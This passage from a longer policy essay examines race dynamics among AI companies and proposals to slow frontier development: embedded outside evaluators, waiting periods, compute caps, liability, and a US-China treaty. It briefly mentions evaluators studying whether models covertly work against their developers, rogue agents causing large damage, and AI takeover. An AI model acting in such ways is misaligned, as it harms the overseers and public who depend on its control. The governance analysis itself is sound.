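Leaders may also believe that they are more careful than their competitors. Suppose Alder thinks that a powerful AI would bring a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if Alder built it and 20 percent if Birch did. By Alder's estimate, every 10 points it adds to its chance of winning then lower the overall danger by 1 point. Since Alder would lose 200 in a catastrophe, that reduction is worth 2, and its gain from cutting the tests rises from 6 to 8. If Birch thinks the same about itself, at least one of them is wrong, but both hurry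 because they think it is safer. Neither becomes more likely to win, and the danger goes up.

Anthropic was founded on a belief of this kind. Amodei writes that a company working as he intended could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. He may be right, but believing that it should stay in front is very convenient for a company that wants to sell products, and outsiders can't easily check whether the belief is true.

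Companies' reactions to a binding rule would separate these explanations better than any of their statements have. A company that thinks the danger is small would see a common limit on speed mostly as lost income. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome the limit, and one that only distrusts its rivals should too, provided the limit really held those rivals back. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for common rules. Signing the White House accord is much weaker evidence. The accord requires little of the companies and can't be enforced, so any of these kinds of company would have signed it.

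## Proposals for slowing AI developers together

AI companies would not need a law or agreement to make them careful if being careful made them money. Amodei's "race to the top" is based on this idea, in which skilled recruits choose the more careful company and its rivals become more careful to win them back.

Such a race has to change two of the numbers in Ada and Ben's first table. In that table, a herder who holds back alone gets 0. Suppose recruits raise this to 2 for a careful AI company. When its rival is careless, the company now gets 2 for staying careful and only 1 for being careless. But when its rival is careful, it still gets 5 for being careless and only 3 for being careful. The game has become chicken, and its stable outcomes have one careful company and one careless one. To make both careful, recruits also have to avoid the careless company enough to lower its payoff from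 5 to below 3. Amodei hopes that what recruits tell the companies they turned down will bring this about, and he adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that some recruits praise a safety practice mainly to show that they will fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much researchers care about it. His bigger complaint is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. He thinks the added caution isn't worth the added speed, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one.

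Shaya Zarkesh makes a similar charge in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit about three months before writing it. In his account, the company first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and finally came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He thinks this put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and gave Chinese developers better models to learn from. He also argues that Anthropic has a motive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because it justifies staying ahead by saying that it can't trust them to lead.

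Zarkesh can't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, and he credits the company with real sacrifices, including its delayed training run. But his objection is strong when it comes to speed. A company can publish its safety tests and keep its lead, but if it slows down, it loses some of the lead that makes others follow its example. The race to the top should therefore work better for encouraging testing and openness than for slowing development.

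### Evaluators inside the companies

To keep its promise to match its competitors' protections, Anthropic needs evidence about what those competitors do. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in each company could supply that evidence. They would change what each company knows about the others without changing the payoffs.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. They received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can look at this material and publish their conclusions.

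The arrangement ran into difficulty in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. A competitor deciding whether to slow down therefore has to trust METR, because the evidence it would need to check METR's findings would also help it race.

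Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should rely on METR as a check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself acknowledges that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons to want more than one evaluator and a legal right of access. The current arrangement still has some value, since rivals would probably notice if Anthropic ended METR's access and would draw their own conclusions.

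OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

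*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

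In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at another safety group warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

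An invented example shows how much the scope matters. Alder and Birch are in a stag hunt, and Alder will be careful only if it thinks Birch is at least 50 percent likely to be careful. Alder's initial estimate is 40 percent. Suppose evaluators always clear a careful company, but also mistakenly clear a careless one 25 percent of the time. A clean report on Birch should then raise Alder's estimate to 73 percent, which is enough for Alder to be careful. If the evaluators see so little that they clear a careless company 80 percent of the time, a clean report raises the estimate only to 45 percent, and Alder races.

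OpenAI's first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards. A rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI had slowed down.

### A legal waiting period

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would bind every frontier developer:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
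2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators get access to every frontier company.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The government paces the frontier by holding back more capable models until safety and security have improved enough.

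The first three mostly make carelessness easier to see and harder to get away with. The fourth reduces the reward for speed. A company that finishes a model first can normally use it straight away to build the next one, and so extend its lead. Amodei would forbid this use for 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people understanding or taking part in the process.

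Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experimental version of this rule, and Amodei said the period could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated the effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

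| | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company trains a new model every 60 days, and each one makes its research 20 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the older model as it would have done in 50 days with the newer one, so the next model is 10 days late. If each model doubled the speed of research, the next one would be 30 days late, so a waiting period has more effect when AI is improving itself quickly. That suits Amodei's purpose, though it won't provide the extra year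 or two that he said would be valuable.

Even these figures may overstate the effect of the 60-day rule. Lifland assumed it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might release a series of modest upgrades that the rule wouldn't cover.

Anthropic's other sacrifice looks smaller still. Lifland estimates that putting off pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers keep finding better methods during those six weeks, which the next training run can use. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridiculed the 14-day wait as absurdly short. Lifland sees it as useful practice for a longer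 one. Both can be right, since the wait causes little delay now but would show whether companies can follow such a rule and whether evaluators can check it.

### Limits on research computing

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the proposal. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. A limit would move much of the 64 percent to serving customers and to safety research.

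They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

A cap slows the experiments that would continue during a waiting period. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a rule delays only training runs, better methods accumulate unused. Progress may then jump when the next run begins, and competitors or foreign spies may have obtained the methods in the meantime. A waiting period may still matter more in the long run, and *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining it with a cap.

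A cap is difficult to apply because someone must decide what counts as capability research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a company under a strict limit would be tempted to call it safety work. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. This rule closes the loophole, but it also makes companies ration some of their safety research.

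Companies could also hide chips from the auditor. Lifland answers that this threatens almost every proposal, including the waiting period, because a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored computers. Auditors need to know how many chips a company has as well as what it does with them.

The extra computing power for safety research may not need to come from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator that limits how much service customers can lose and how late each new capability can arrive. In this scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator's limit on lateness rules out the longest delays, so this result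 is weak evidence against a cap meant to delay development by a year.

Amodei prefers to hold back a dangerous model until its developer has made it safe enough, which would cause little delay if models turn out to be safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that this approach may stop a company too late. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure may approve weak cases. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, but it slows harmless research along with dangerous research.

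### Making developers pay for harm

Liability directly reduces the profit from carelessness, because a company has to compensate outsiders it harms. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside any new law, so that a company that follows the rules can still be sued if it fails to take reasonable care.

The threat of a lawsuit over a catastrophe would not make Alder keep its tests, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability for smaller accidents can make it keep them, and so also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Alder gains 6 on average by shortening its tests. Suppose shorter tests also add 20 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost outsiders 50, an amount Alder can afford. If a court would make Alder pay for that accident, shortening the tests adds an expected loss of 10, which leaves Alder 4 worse off on average.

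This works only if carelessness causes small accidents as well as large ones, and if courts can trace the harm to the company. The company must also be large enough to pay for the damage. Amodei fears that a group of rogue agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay for that, but a start-up with an equally dangerous model would go bankrupt and leave its victims to bear most of the losses.

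A rule based on reasonable care has another weakness in a race, because courts often consider what other companies do when they decide what is reasonable. If every developer drops the same test, it becomes harder to prove that any of them was careless. Written safety requirements would give judges a firmer standard. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is essential but not enough on its own.

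### Agreement between companies

Rivals could also agree to slow down. Each could then make its restraint depend on the others', as participants in Ostrom's experiments could when they were able to talk. Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to speak to each other directly, Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*.

They would also need something to measure. On 22 November OpenAI published figures showing how well its models predict text after pretraining, which AI companies normally guard closely, and proposed shared measures of safety. Zarkesh called this an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also warned that the prediction measure may happen to favour OpenAI and is only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safeguards change what a model can do. Any measure would favour some company,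 and its rivals could find respectable reasons to reject it.

American antitrust law hinders the simplest agreements because it generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, which is how cartels raise prices. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) opposes an antitrust exemption and calls the companies' request for one "a ruse".

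Their suspicion is reasonable, since AI companies would earn more if they competed less. But the effect on customers depends on the agreement. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a limit on research raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would get more at first, whereas a cartel would give them less, but they would lose later because better models would arrive more slowly. An agreement to postpone releases would give customers only safety in return for the delay. A government could avoid much of the problem by setting the limit itself, so that the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

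A law can still protect the companies that are already ahead. Matthew Petti argued in Reason in September that the AI safety movement would leave the technology to an "unaccountable monopoly" and deprive the public of the knowledge and tools it needs to defend itself. A cap on the share of chips used for research could widen the leader's advantage. Suppose Alder, the leading company, has 100,000 chips and uses 64,000 for research, while a newcomer uses all of its 10,000. Alder does 6.4 times as much research. If both can use only 15 percent of their chips for research, Alder uses 15,000 and the newcomer 1,500, so Alder does ten times as much.

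Exempting small companies would let the newcomer use all 10,000 again, but several exempt companies could together undo the slowdown. The objection that the rules protect incumbents is therefore a stronger reason to design them carefully than to have none, unless the danger is small enough that more competition is worth the risk. The rules could, for instance, lower the allowed share as a company grows.

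### Agreement between countries

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

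They propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with these main terms:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Governments track AI chips and keep any group of more than 16 powerful ones, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities.
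- Countries ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.

The treaty would still let people use existing models. It would change governments' incentives by letting each see whether the other is cheating and by penalising countries that stay outside, with sanctions if necessary. Inspectors would have a realistic chance of finding large violations, because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

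Better methods let developers build a stronger model with the same number of operations, so a limit on training alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. Research is harder to police than chips, and they would use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. The research restrictions would be the most intrusive part of the treaty, and Petti's objection is stronger against them than against a cap on a few large companies. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up benefits of AI and America's lead, and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

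Many people oppose even a domestic slowdown because it might give China the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

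These figures allow a rough test of the 15 percent cap. If both companies started by putting 64 percent of their computing into capability research, the American one could cut its share to 18 percent and still keep pace. At 15 percent, its research would run about 10 percent slower than its rival's, so it would lose about a month of its lead every ten months. A six-month lead would then last about five years if nothing else changed, but a great deal could. Parrack considers whether China might pool its chips when American companies can't, and whether export controls on chips might fail.

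A lead is also worth less if a rival can copy it. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones or steal the American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. Parrack argues that pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules before an international agreement.

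How much domestic rules can achieve depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks as small as Amodei hopes would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan makes sense if China would rather stop together than race, as in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a pause without verification would only help China catch up.

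Contacts between the American and Chinese governments on AI are modest so far. Amodei welcomed steps that the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other is advancing. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the governments' existing AI talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Neither government would have to slow down while inspectors developed these methods, but both would need them before they could safely agree to slow down.
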